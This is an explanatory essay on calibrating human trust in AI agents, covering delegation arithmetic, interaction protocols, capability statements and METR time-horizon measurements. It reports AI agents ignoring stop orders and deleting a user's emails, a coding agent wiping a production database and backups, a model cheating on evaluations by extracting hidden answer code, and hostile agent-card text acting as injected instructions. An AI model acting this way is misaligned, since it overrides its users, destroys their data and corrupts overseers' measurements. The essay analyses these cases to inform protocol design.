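# Shared protocols for calibrating trust between people and AI collaborators

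## Calibrated trust and interaction protocols

A shared interaction protocol is an agreed set of messages and rules by which a person and an AI system tell each other what they can do, how sure they are and what they have promised. The aim is for each to rely on the other as much as the other's reliability warrants. Research on the subject draws partly on studies of how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators come to trust automatic equipment, and partly on computer science work on how one program in a system of many should judge whether to depend on another. Calibrating trust matters more now that people hand work to AI agents, programs that act through a person's email, files and login keys as well as answering questions.

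In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to tidy old email. She asked it to look through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages anyway. Her screenshots, described by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing the processes.

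Yue had reason to rely on the agent because the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. She "got overconfident", she said in a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her real inbox was far larger. A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, OpenClaw compresses the earlier text, a step known as compaction. Yue believes compaction dropped her instruction, but she was not certain that this fully explained what happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and wondering whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it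 had violated it. Unless the agent was simply echoing her question, that reply is hard to reconcile with a lost instruction, and it is a reason to be cautious about any agent's account of its own conduct.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "overconfident" to describe several things that a protocol designer has to distinguish. Trust is one party's expectation that another will perform well and act as agreed, when the first party stands to lose if the other does not. Trustworthiness is how well the other party actually performs and keeps its agreements on a given kind of task. Reliance is the observable act of following advice or handing over a task.

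The usual starting point for relating trust to reliance is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar equipment. Lee and See found that earlier writers disagreed about whether trust was a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. To resolve this, they borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. The two often don't match. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, and an overloaded operator may use one she hardly trusts. So counting how often people accept an AI's advice is not enough to measure their trust in it.

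Lee and See define trust in terms of an agent helping a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, without mentioning agreements. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, add a contractual form of trust, the belief that the other party will keep to a specific contract, and treat trustworthiness as the property that determines whether it will. This form is more useful for protocols because a contract gives both sides something to check. Yue's agent may well have been competent at sorting mail, but it failed to wait.

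Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness across tasks and over time. Lee and See credit the idea to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994, but later surveys tend to build on Lee and See's own review. Overtrust is trust above what trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Undertrust is trust below the warranted level, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", which causes confusion because some psychologists use that word for a separate attitude of wariness that can exist alongside trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, favour this two-part view, though they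 concede that researchers have tested it little. The view does fit the familiar case of a person who hands over a job and watches it closely.

Besides trust that matches a system's capability on average, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large change in what the system can do produces a similarly large change in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. Yue's mistake looks like a lapse of specificity, because she extended the trust that the agent had earned on a small inbox to a large one. Lee and See also distinguish performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Yue's weeks of success were evidence only of performance. If she had also known about the agent's process, specifically that long sessions trigger compaction, which can lose instructions, she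 would have known where the agent's record stopped being informative.

### Accurate reports and a user who ignores them

"Calibrated" has a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. A confidence report states, as a probability or in equivalent words, how likely a particular answer or task is to turn out right. Such reports show calibrated confidence when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers reported at 80% are right. Calibrated confidence describes only the reports, not how anyone uses them.

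Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and would complete 54 of those correctly. It reports 50% confidence on the other 40 and would complete 20 correctly, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. Two users ignore these reports. One delegates every task and so trusts the agent too much on the 40 hard ones. The other delegates nothing and so trusts it too little on the 60 easy ones. More accurate reports would not help either user.

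A user can also have well-calibrated trust in a system whose reports are badly calibrated. If the user has learned that "90%" from that system means about 70%, they can discount its reports accordingly. An agent that reported 74% on every one of the 100 tasks would again be perfectly calibrated, since 74 would succeed, but its reports would not help the user choose among the tasks. Such reports lack discrimination, the degree to which a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

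### When delegation pays

Whether a given level of trust is too high depends on what the person could do instead. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, set out a simple version of the choice. A completed task is worth r. Doing it oneself costs effort e and always succeeds, so it yields r − e. Delegating costs a fee c, smaller than e, which the user pays whether or not the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating yields pr − c on average. Delegation is the better choice when

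pr − c > r − e, that is, when p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. Delegating saves the user e − c, and dividing by r gives that saving as a share of what is at stake. The larger the share, the less reliable an agent needs to be. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. A user who does the task alone then always gets 6, and the alternatives compare as follows.

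| Agent's true chance of success | Yield from delegating | Better choice | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | Do it oneself | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | Do it oneself | 2 |
| 0.7 | 6 | Either | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | Delegate | 2 |
| 1.0 | 9 | Delegate | 3 |

The loss from a wrong choice grows by 1 unit for every 10 percentage points between the agent's true success rate and the threshold. Because the threshold is above one half, the worst case of overtrust (delegating to an agent that always fails) loses 7 units, while the worst case of undertrust loses 3. Misjudging the success rate loses nothing on that task if the estimate and the true rate are on the same side of the threshold. For example, someone who believes an agent succeeds 95% of the time when the true rate is 75% is still right to delegate.

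That last kind of error is still dangerous, because the threshold can change. Arghal and colleagues assume that when an agent fails, the user loses only the fee and the result. Agents with access to live systems can do much more damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a claim by the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, that a coding agent deleted its production database and the backups in nine seconds in April 2026. If a failure also destroys something worth L, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − (e − c)/(r + L). With L = 20, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the user who believed 95% when the truth was 75% now delegates when they should not. Dropping the assumption that people always succeed at their own work lowers the threshold. If the user completes the task with probability q, it becomes q − (e −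 c)/r, so for someone who succeeds nine times in ten it falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

With the original values of r, e and c, the user who delegates all 100 tasks gets 640, and the user who delegates none gets 600. A third user delegates only the 60 tasks reported at 90%, which gives her 480, and does the rest herself for another 240, making 720 in total. The agent and its reports are the same in all three cases, but only the third user adjusts her reliance to the difference between the tasks. With the agent that reports 74% for every task, a sensible user would delegate everything and get 640.

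Calibrated trust does not always improve joint performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting experimental results. One reason it gives is that calibration hardly matters when the person and the machine tend to do well and badly on the same cases. A person who would make the same mistakes as the machine gains little from knowing when to overrule it.

### What a protocol adds

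None of this requires a protocol yet, because a good interface could display the confidence reports and a well-behaved model could provide them unprompted. An interaction protocol is a set of agreed message types, with rules for when each party sends them and what each party must do next. It lets both sides know which signals to expect, what each signal means, and what follows if one is missing or false.

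Yue's evening shows why each part is useful. No rule required the agent to send a message when compaction removed a standing instruction, so Yue could infer nothing from its silence. If such a rule had existed and the software had followed it, silence would have meant that her instruction still held. Her attempts to stop the agent show why the meaning of messages matters. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who told her that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message built in. She had typed longer phrases. If those readers were right, the system had a stop signal, but she did not know what to type.

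"Don't action until I tell you to" is already a small protocol rule, since it makes deletion depend on an approval message and keeps the agent waiting if none arrives. But the rule existed only in the chat, so it lasted only as long as the chat text did. Afterwards the agent wrote a similar rule into a memory file, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, survives compaction. That is an improvement, but the rule still works only if the model reads it and complies. An agreement that nothing enforces can raise a user's trust without making the agent more trustworthy. A check in the surrounding software that blocked deletion without a recorded approval would not depend on the model.

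Protocols also put duties on the person, who must answer requests for approval and say plainly what the agent may do. The National Academies' committee asks designers to go beyond transparency and explanation and support directability, the ability of each party to influence the other's behaviour. Showing a person the agent's plan is not enough if the person cannot interrupt it. Tielman and colleagues place the obligation in an AI system's contract on its developer, which seems right because the system has nothing of its own to forfeit if the contract is broken.

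The central difficulty for any such protocol is that a signal can raise a person's confidence without improving the decision to rely. Suppose the agent with the 100 tasks starts attaching "I have checked this carefully" to every one, whether or not its work is right. The user who had been delegating 60 tasks now delegates all 100, and her return falls from 720 to 640. The user who had been delegating none also delegates all 100, and his return rises from 600 to 640. Neither can tell a good task from a bad one any better than before. Visser and colleagues find the same confusion in research on explanations of AI output, where many studies aim to increase trust. They argue that more trust corrects undertrust, but that correcting overtrust requires people to recognise the particular cases in which relying would be wrong, since lowering trust across the board would reduce good reliance along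 with bad. A system that is paid when people choose it may even have an incentive to send the reassuring message. A protocol should therefore be judged by how well it helps people separate the tasks to delegate from the ones to keep, which a survey of their trust in the system does not measure.

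## Proposed protocols and what one exchange contains

Several ideas in current protocols come from research on teamwork that is older than language models. In papers from 2004 and 2005, Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, and his colleagues argued that automation would need to enter into the Basic Compact to be a good team member. This is the agreement, usually unspoken, that people make when they work together. Each party agrees to keep the work coordinated, even if that means setting aside a short-term aim of its own. Each also agrees to correct mistaken assumptions when it notices them and to announce when it intends to drop out. Klein and his colleagues illustrate the last duty with a driver rushing someone to hospital. She breaks the ordinary rules of the road but switches on her hazard lights, so other drivers know not to rely on those rules to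 predict her movements. An autopilot fails in this duty when it reaches the limit of what it can correct and hands back control without warning.

Klein and colleagues doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter the compact. People keep renewing it through small signs of attention, such as taking turns in conversation and checking that the other person has understood. Language models now produce these signs fluently, so the signs are weaker evidence from a model than from a person. An agent that has lost the instruction governing its work can still reply as attentively as before.

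Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues drew on related ideas to develop coactive design, a method for designers that they set out at length in 2014. The designer breaks a job into subtasks and asks who can do each one and how the other party could help. The answers lead to requirements for observability (each party can see the other's status and knowledge of the task), predictability (each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it) and directability, which the National Academies' committee also asks for. An agent that archives email could meet these requirements by listing the messages it is about to move, moving only those, and stopping when told to. Johnson and colleagues also include help that the job does not strictly require, such as a message that one is running late. Much of a protocol for calibrating trust consists of such messages, which seem unnecessary while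 the work is going well.

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies to people and agents the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what distinguishes a shared activity from two activities that happen side by side. Both parties must be committed to the joint activity, so neither holds intentions that conflict with the plan, and both make a new plan if something goes wrong. They must respond to each other's intentions and actions, and be willing to help each other within reason. Their detailed plans must also mesh. Two flatmates who both intend to clean the living room fail this condition if one will use only ecological products and the other secretly adds chemicals to the bucket.

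Bratman distinguishes responsiveness in making plans from responsiveness in carrying them out. Flatmates who agree that one will vacuum in the morning and the other will mop in the evening have made their plans fit, but they don't interact while working. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and does not count it as full collaboration. Delegation to an agent is often like this, because the person describes the job and leaves. If conditions change halfway through, an agreement that covers only the plan gives neither party a way to respond.

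Bratman's analysis covers pairs of equals and excludes activities in which one person has authority over the others, such as an orchestra with a conductor. But a person who delegates to an agent has authority over it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows a model to pursue only the goals that its instructions entail, so the model cannot join in for its own reasons as an equal can. Whether language models have intentions is contested, but a protocol can still require the conduct Bratman describes, such as adjusting to the other party and asking for help. Cila turns Bratman's conditions into 11 questions for designers and leaves the designers to choose the messages.

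### Protocols for language-model agents

The Cross-Species Trust Calibration protocol specifies the messages that experts and AI agents exchange. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of three modules in a system for groups of experts and agents. The other two are a shared database describing the current situation and a module that assigns tasks. When an agent finishes a task, it must submit a packet containing its answer, a confidence value such as 0.92, a rationale in ordinary language, and pointers to the database items it used. The expert replies with a decision to accept or reject the answer, a tag giving the reason (such as a factual error, outdated data or a logical flaw), and a correction. A rejected task goes back into the queue with this feedback attached, usually for a different agent.

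The name suggests that the protocol adjusts the expert's trust, but it contains no variable for trust. The protocol updates the AI instead. The system stores the packets and the feedback and retrains the agents on them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong their predictions are:

L_adapt = L_dec + λ L_tag.

Here L_dec is the error in predicting whether the expert will accept an answer, L_tag is the error in predicting which tag the expert will choose, and λ sets the weight of L_tag. An agent trained this way learns what experts approve of, which matches what is correct only when the experts judge correctly. Neither term includes the expert's correction or the eventual result. The protocol also never checks how often answers marked 0.92 are right, so the confidence values may not be calibrated.

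Melih and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated chemical spill in a city. Six people with relevant expertise worked in teams of three alongside five agents built on the Qwen-VL model. The full system averaged 31.5 simulated casualties over 20 runs. The average was 112.9 when one commander could only accept or reject a complete plan from the agents, 185.4 when the people worked without agents, and 240.1 when the agents worked alone. Removing only the trust protocol raised casualties to 119.5 and lowered the experts' reported trust from 8.7 out of 10 to 2.1.

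These figures deserve little weight. Three of the four main conditions used people, with 20 runs per condition and three seats per run. Only six participants shared those seats, so each would have sat through about 30 hour-long sessions. The 20 runs per condition are therefore repeated measurements of the same few people, and Melih and colleagues report neither the order in which teams met the conditions nor any significance tests. If the ranges they print are standard deviations, the difference in casualties between the full system and the accept-or-reject version is more than six standard deviations, far larger than experiments with people usually produce. The accept-or-reject version was also a weak comparison, because each rejection forced the agents to start again. The paper shows signs of careless preparation too, since it labels one of its figures a "placeholder" and cites the same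 reference for both a method of decentralised machine learning and language models' ability to model other minds.

Even at face value, the experiment shows only that trust was higher with the protocol. Melih and colleagues acknowledge that the agents still made errors when trust was 8.7, but they don't report how often the experts accepted a wrong answer. Their measures include how often experts overrode task assignments, which would have been some evidence about reliance, but they give no result for it. Removing the protocol took away the confidence values, rationales, evidence and structured feedback together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The retraining remains largely untested because, as Melih and colleagues say, the hour-long sessions were too short to evaluate it fully. The packet is still a reasonable format, mainly because experts can follow its pointers to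 the evidence and check it.

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an agent that acts in the world must work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the agent must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a scope that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations. The agent must ask for a wider scope before going beyond the agreed one, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Any sub-agents it uses must work within the same scope and obey the same requests to stop.

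OpenAI also asks for a written record of the scope, with fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. A record held by the platform would also survive compaction. OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, because a user who has to confirm every trivial step may start confirming all actions without considering them.

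The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says in it that its production models do not yet fully conform. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it introduced the scope rule in September 2025 and has revised the *Model Spec* twice since the October version, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI mentions no change to the scope rule in its notes on those revisions, but it refers to unspecified minor edits in both. The August revision added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which moves the *Model Spec* closer to requiring capability statements.

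Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets agents from different developers find each other and exchange work. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives its name, provider, network address, accepted formats and skills. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* dates version 1.0 to March 2026. In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the skill entry lists an identifier, a name, a description, tags, an example request, and input and output formats, but no success rate. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and says they represent behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", without saying how likely.

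A card may carry a digital signature. To check it, the receiving program converts the card's text to a standard form and uses the signer's key to test whether the signature matches. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a valid signature shows that a recognised signer issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, provided the receiver has decided which signers to recognise. A valid signature does not show that the agent can do what the card claims. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat a card as untrusted input because its text enters the receiving model's context, where a hostile description could act as an instruction.

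A2A also differs from coactive design on observability. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work from declared capabilities and the information they exchange, and need not reveal their plans or how their tools work. Competing companies can therefore connect their agents without exposing how they are built. But a client that cannot see the plan can judge the agent only by its declared capabilities and its results, so an inaccurate declaration does more harm.

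| Proposal | Signals | Direction | What someone can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Corrections of mistaken assumptions; notice of withdrawal | Both ways | Whether a notice arrived; a missing one may come to light only after the damage |
| Coactive design | Status, intended actions, directions; the designer chooses their form | Both ways | Whether the status is accurate and the other party follows directions, if the designer builds in a test |
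| Shared cooperative activity | Plans, adjustments, offers of help and requests for it; no fixed form | Both ways | Conduct, but not the intentions behind it |
| Cross-Species Trust Calibration | Answer, confidence, rationale, evidence; then decision, tag, correction | Packet from agent to person; feedback from person to agent | Whether the evidence supports the answer; the protocol includes no check on the confidence value |
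| *Model Spec* scope | Proposed limits, approval, requests for a wider scope, orders to stop | Both ways | Tools, cost and time, if the platform keeps the record and compares actions with it |
| Agent card | Skills, formats, address, optional signature | From the agent to any client | Who signed the card and whether anyone has changed it; not whether the skills work |

None of these proposals covers a task from start to finish. Agent cards come before the work, the scope rule limits it, and the trust protocol's packet arrives when the task is done. None requires anyone to record whether a confidence report turned out to be right.

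### A constructed exchange

In this invented example, Ruth runs a mail-order seed company and wants an agent to move her customer database of 2 million records to a new server over a weekend. The shop must be open by 7 am on Monday.

On Friday the agent sends a capability statement. The agent can copy records between the two database products, compare the copy with the original, and switch the shop's software to the new server. It cannot test card payments because it has no login for the payment system. It has completed 44 of 50 earlier migrations on time, all with fewer than 1 million records. So Ruth asks a colleague to test payments on Sunday evening. Without the statement, she might assume that the agent would test them, and payments would go untested until customers used them on Monday morning.

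Ruth replies with her constraints. The old database must stay intact until she personally approves its deletion. The agent may take the shop offline from 10 pm on Saturday and may spend up to $300 on temporary servers. The shop must be running on one working database, new or old, by 6 pm on Sunday. Her hosting company does not give the agent permission to delete the old database, so this limit does not depend on the agent remembering it. Without these constraints, the agent could reasonably treat deleting the old database as part of tidying up, and an error discovered later would be permanent.

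Next, the agent tries the procedure on 20,000 records and sends a confidence report, giving an 85% chance that the full migration will pass every check by 6 pm on Sunday. This report has to come after the constraints because the deadline is part of what counts as success. With the payoffs used earlier, the delegation threshold is 70% if the old database is safe and 90% if a failure would destroy it. At 85%, Ruth should delegate only if the old database is safe. Without the report, she would have only the agent's general record, which is 88% but comes from smaller databases.

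In the report, the agent predicts what will happen but does not commit to doing anything, so it also sends a promise. Once Ruth has approved and a test of the backup has succeeded, the agent will start the migration at 10 pm on Saturday, report at noon on Sunday, and by 6 pm either finish or return the shop to the old database. The promise specifies who owes what to whom and on what condition, which are the elements of a formal commitment. The agent also schedules a job that will reconnect the old database at 6 pm unless the log shows that the migration is complete. Without a promise, Ruth could not tell from silence at noon on Sunday whether the agent was working normally or had never started.

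At noon the agent sends its progress report. It has copied 1.6 million records, but 12,000 others contain dates in a format the new database rejects. The chance of finishing everything by 6 pm has fallen to 60%. The affected records all belong to closed accounts, and the agent proposes leaving them until the following week. Without the report, Ruth would lose the six hours she still has to change the plan.

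Ruth accepts the proposal and releases the agent from moving those 12,000 records that weekend. The rest of the promise stands. At 4:40 pm the agent reports that it has finished, with a count of 1,988,000 records and the results of a comparison that Ruth's colleague can run again. Without the release, the agent would have to keep trying to move the 12,000 records and perhaps give up the whole migration at 6 pm. Leaving out the completion message would be worse, because the scheduled job would find no entry in the log and reconnect the old database at 6 pm. Orders from the previous 80 minutes would then be on the new server, and later ones would go to the old.

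Ruth waits a week before recording the outcome, since some errors take time to appear. The record includes the terms, both confidence reports, the release and the results of the checks. The hosting company's software fills in as much of this as it can from its own logs, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account. Without this record, Ruth would have no past results to compare with the agent's next report of 85%, and would have to judge it by her impression of the weekend.

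The agent kept its promise this weekend, because Ruth released it from the part it did not perform. The two confidence reports are harder to score because they were about the full migration, which Ruth cut short, so nobody will know whether the agent would have finished it in time. Counting the reports as wrong would penalise the agent for warning her early, but leaving them out would let an agent improve its record by proposing a smaller job whenever a large one was going badly. Ruth and the agent's developer need to choose a rule before the work starts, when neither knows which one will favour the agent.

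## Stating what the AI can and cannot do

Ruth could act on the capability statement her agent sent on Friday because it gave a count of past successes, the size of the databases behind that count, and one job the agent lacked the login to do. Most descriptions of AI systems are much vaguer. "Can write software" is true of an agent that fixes nine bugs in ten and of one that fixes one in ten, and no failure would prove it false, so it doesn't help a user choose which tasks to hand over.

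### What a usable statement contains

A usable statement needs six entries, shown here for an invented coding agent.

| Entry | Example | What the user cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Fixing reported bugs in Python web applications of up to 50,000 lines | Whether the record applies to the job at hand |
| Conditions of testing | One attempt per bug, two hours each, no human help; a developer reviewed every fix | Whether the agent would do as well in the user's own setting |
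| Success rate | 164 of 200 bugs fixed | Whether the agent is above the delegation threshold |
| Known failures | In 12 of the 36 failures, the fix passed the tests but broke another feature | Which results to check, and how |
| Tools and permissions | Can edit code and run tests; cannot reach the live database | What the agent can finish, and what it can damage |
| Date | Tested on 3 November 2026, with the model version and settings | Whether the record describes the current system |

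The success rate should be given as a count because a percentage doesn't show how many tests were run. A result of 164 in 200 is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 87% for the true rate, so the agent meets a user's threshold of 70% but not one of 90%. Ruth's agent had succeeded in 44 of 50 migrations, which gives a range of about 76% to 94%. Even if her database had been the same size as the earlier ones, she could not have known from that record whether the agent was above the 90% threshold that applies when a failure would destroy the old database.

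Known failures matter most when they are easy to mistake for successes. When a fix fails its tests, the user loses the fee and tries something else, but it may take days to discover that a fix that passed its tests broke the checkout page.

Tools and permissions need their own entry because they can change while the model stays the same. An agent that gains a login to the live database is no better at fixing bugs, but its mistakes can do far more damage. The software can also check this entry before the agent commits to work it lacks the tools or permissions to do.

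Some of the same contents appear in research on explaining AI to people without technical training. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 12 forms of explanation with 32 laypeople, includes a system's performance and the data behind it as necessary supplementary information. Its list is for systems that classify or predict, so it lacks the entry for permissions that an agent acting on a user's accounts needs.

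### Time horizons as capability statements

The best-known numerical statements of what AI models can do probably come from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, so a model with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours.

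To find the horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, then fits a curve for each model that relates task length to the chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies that k is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 70% of the time on tasks of about 68 minutes and 90% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes. A user with a delegation threshold of 70% who took "almost five hours" as the limit would hand over tasks up to about four times too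 long. With a threshold of 90%, the tasks could be more than 40 times too long. The 7-minute figure is rough because it depends on the curve fitting well far from its midpoint.

The figure for a given model also moves when METR changes its method. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a new set of tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The intervals around such estimates were very wide, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A capability statement that quotes a horizon therefore needs the date and version of the measurement as well as the version of the model.

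A much larger discrepancy appeared in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

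Counting cheated runs as successes raises the estimate, but a user who delegates real work would seldom want them counted that way. An agent that passes a company's tests without solving the problem has produced a failure that looks like a success. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to delegation, and the tendency to cheat belongs under known failures. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which is another reason to disregard the upper figure.

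Newer measurements suggest that the kind of task matters even more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests included longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on automatically checked coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do work that depends on judgement.

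Testing conditions can matter as much. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. That estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with METR's figures. But it suggests that a horizon measured with written reasoning may not apply when someone turns that reasoning off to save time or money.

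Two comparisons with ordinary work suggest caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. He calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The size of these ratios is uncertain, because they are one commentator's calculations and compare extrapolations with records of a different mix of work. But the extrapolated horizons are plausibly longer than those in ordinary work, because benchmark designers favour tasks that a program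 can mark right or wrong.

### Telling people about limits before they start

Even an accurate statement is useful only if it changes how people judge the system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 UK adults. Each participant assessed 15 predictions from a system that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. For each case they saw a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how familiar the image was to the system, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. They never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment measured trust case by case but not reliance.

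Participants received one of five introductions. The first contained no examples. Three others contained two examples each: two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth had one of each and also disclosed the limitation that rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of a photograph could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion.

People who learned of the limitation trusted the predictions more. Their ratings averaged about 73, compared with 67 in the group without examples. Most of that gap remained after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for differences such as participants' general propensity to trust. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

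The study does not show that the disclosure itself caused the six-point difference in trust. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the limitation, and that difference was not statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was better placed. Ventura and colleagues compared the case ratings with six measures of the system's performance, and the disclosure group differed in calibration from the group without examples on only three. They describe no rotated or blurred images among the 15 cases, so knowing the limitation could not help anyone spot which predictions were wrong.

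Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings departed from performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Some of that gap may come from the measure itself, because several of the benchmarks varied with the set of cases. Even people who gave every prediction the same rating would have appeared better calibrated on some sets than on others. The two influences were much closer for the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases.

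Experiments cited by Ventura and colleagues differ on whether an early disclosure still matters once people have seen the system work. In some, the accuracy people observed outweighed the accuracy they read about, while in others first impressions persisted. The answer probably depends on how often the disclosed problem occurs. Users will soon see for themselves a problem that affects one case in three. But if a system fails on one case in a hundred, there is an 86% chance that 15 cases will include no failures, and a user who judges by experience will conclude that nothing is wrong. A warning about compaction would have been most useful to Summer Yue when she moved from the test inbox to the large one, which is a reason to repeat a disclosure when the conditions it describes arise.

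### Three places a statement can come from

Asking the model itself takes little effort, and its answer, unlike a published document, can address the exact task at hand. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

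In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After seeing their own results, some models became choosier. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose, although its stated chances of success stayed well above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. A protocol should therefore record both which jobs a model accepts and the chances of success it states, because its decisions can improve while its stated chances remain too high.

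Working through a task did not reliably improve models' estimates of whether they would succeed. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step of a software repair, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

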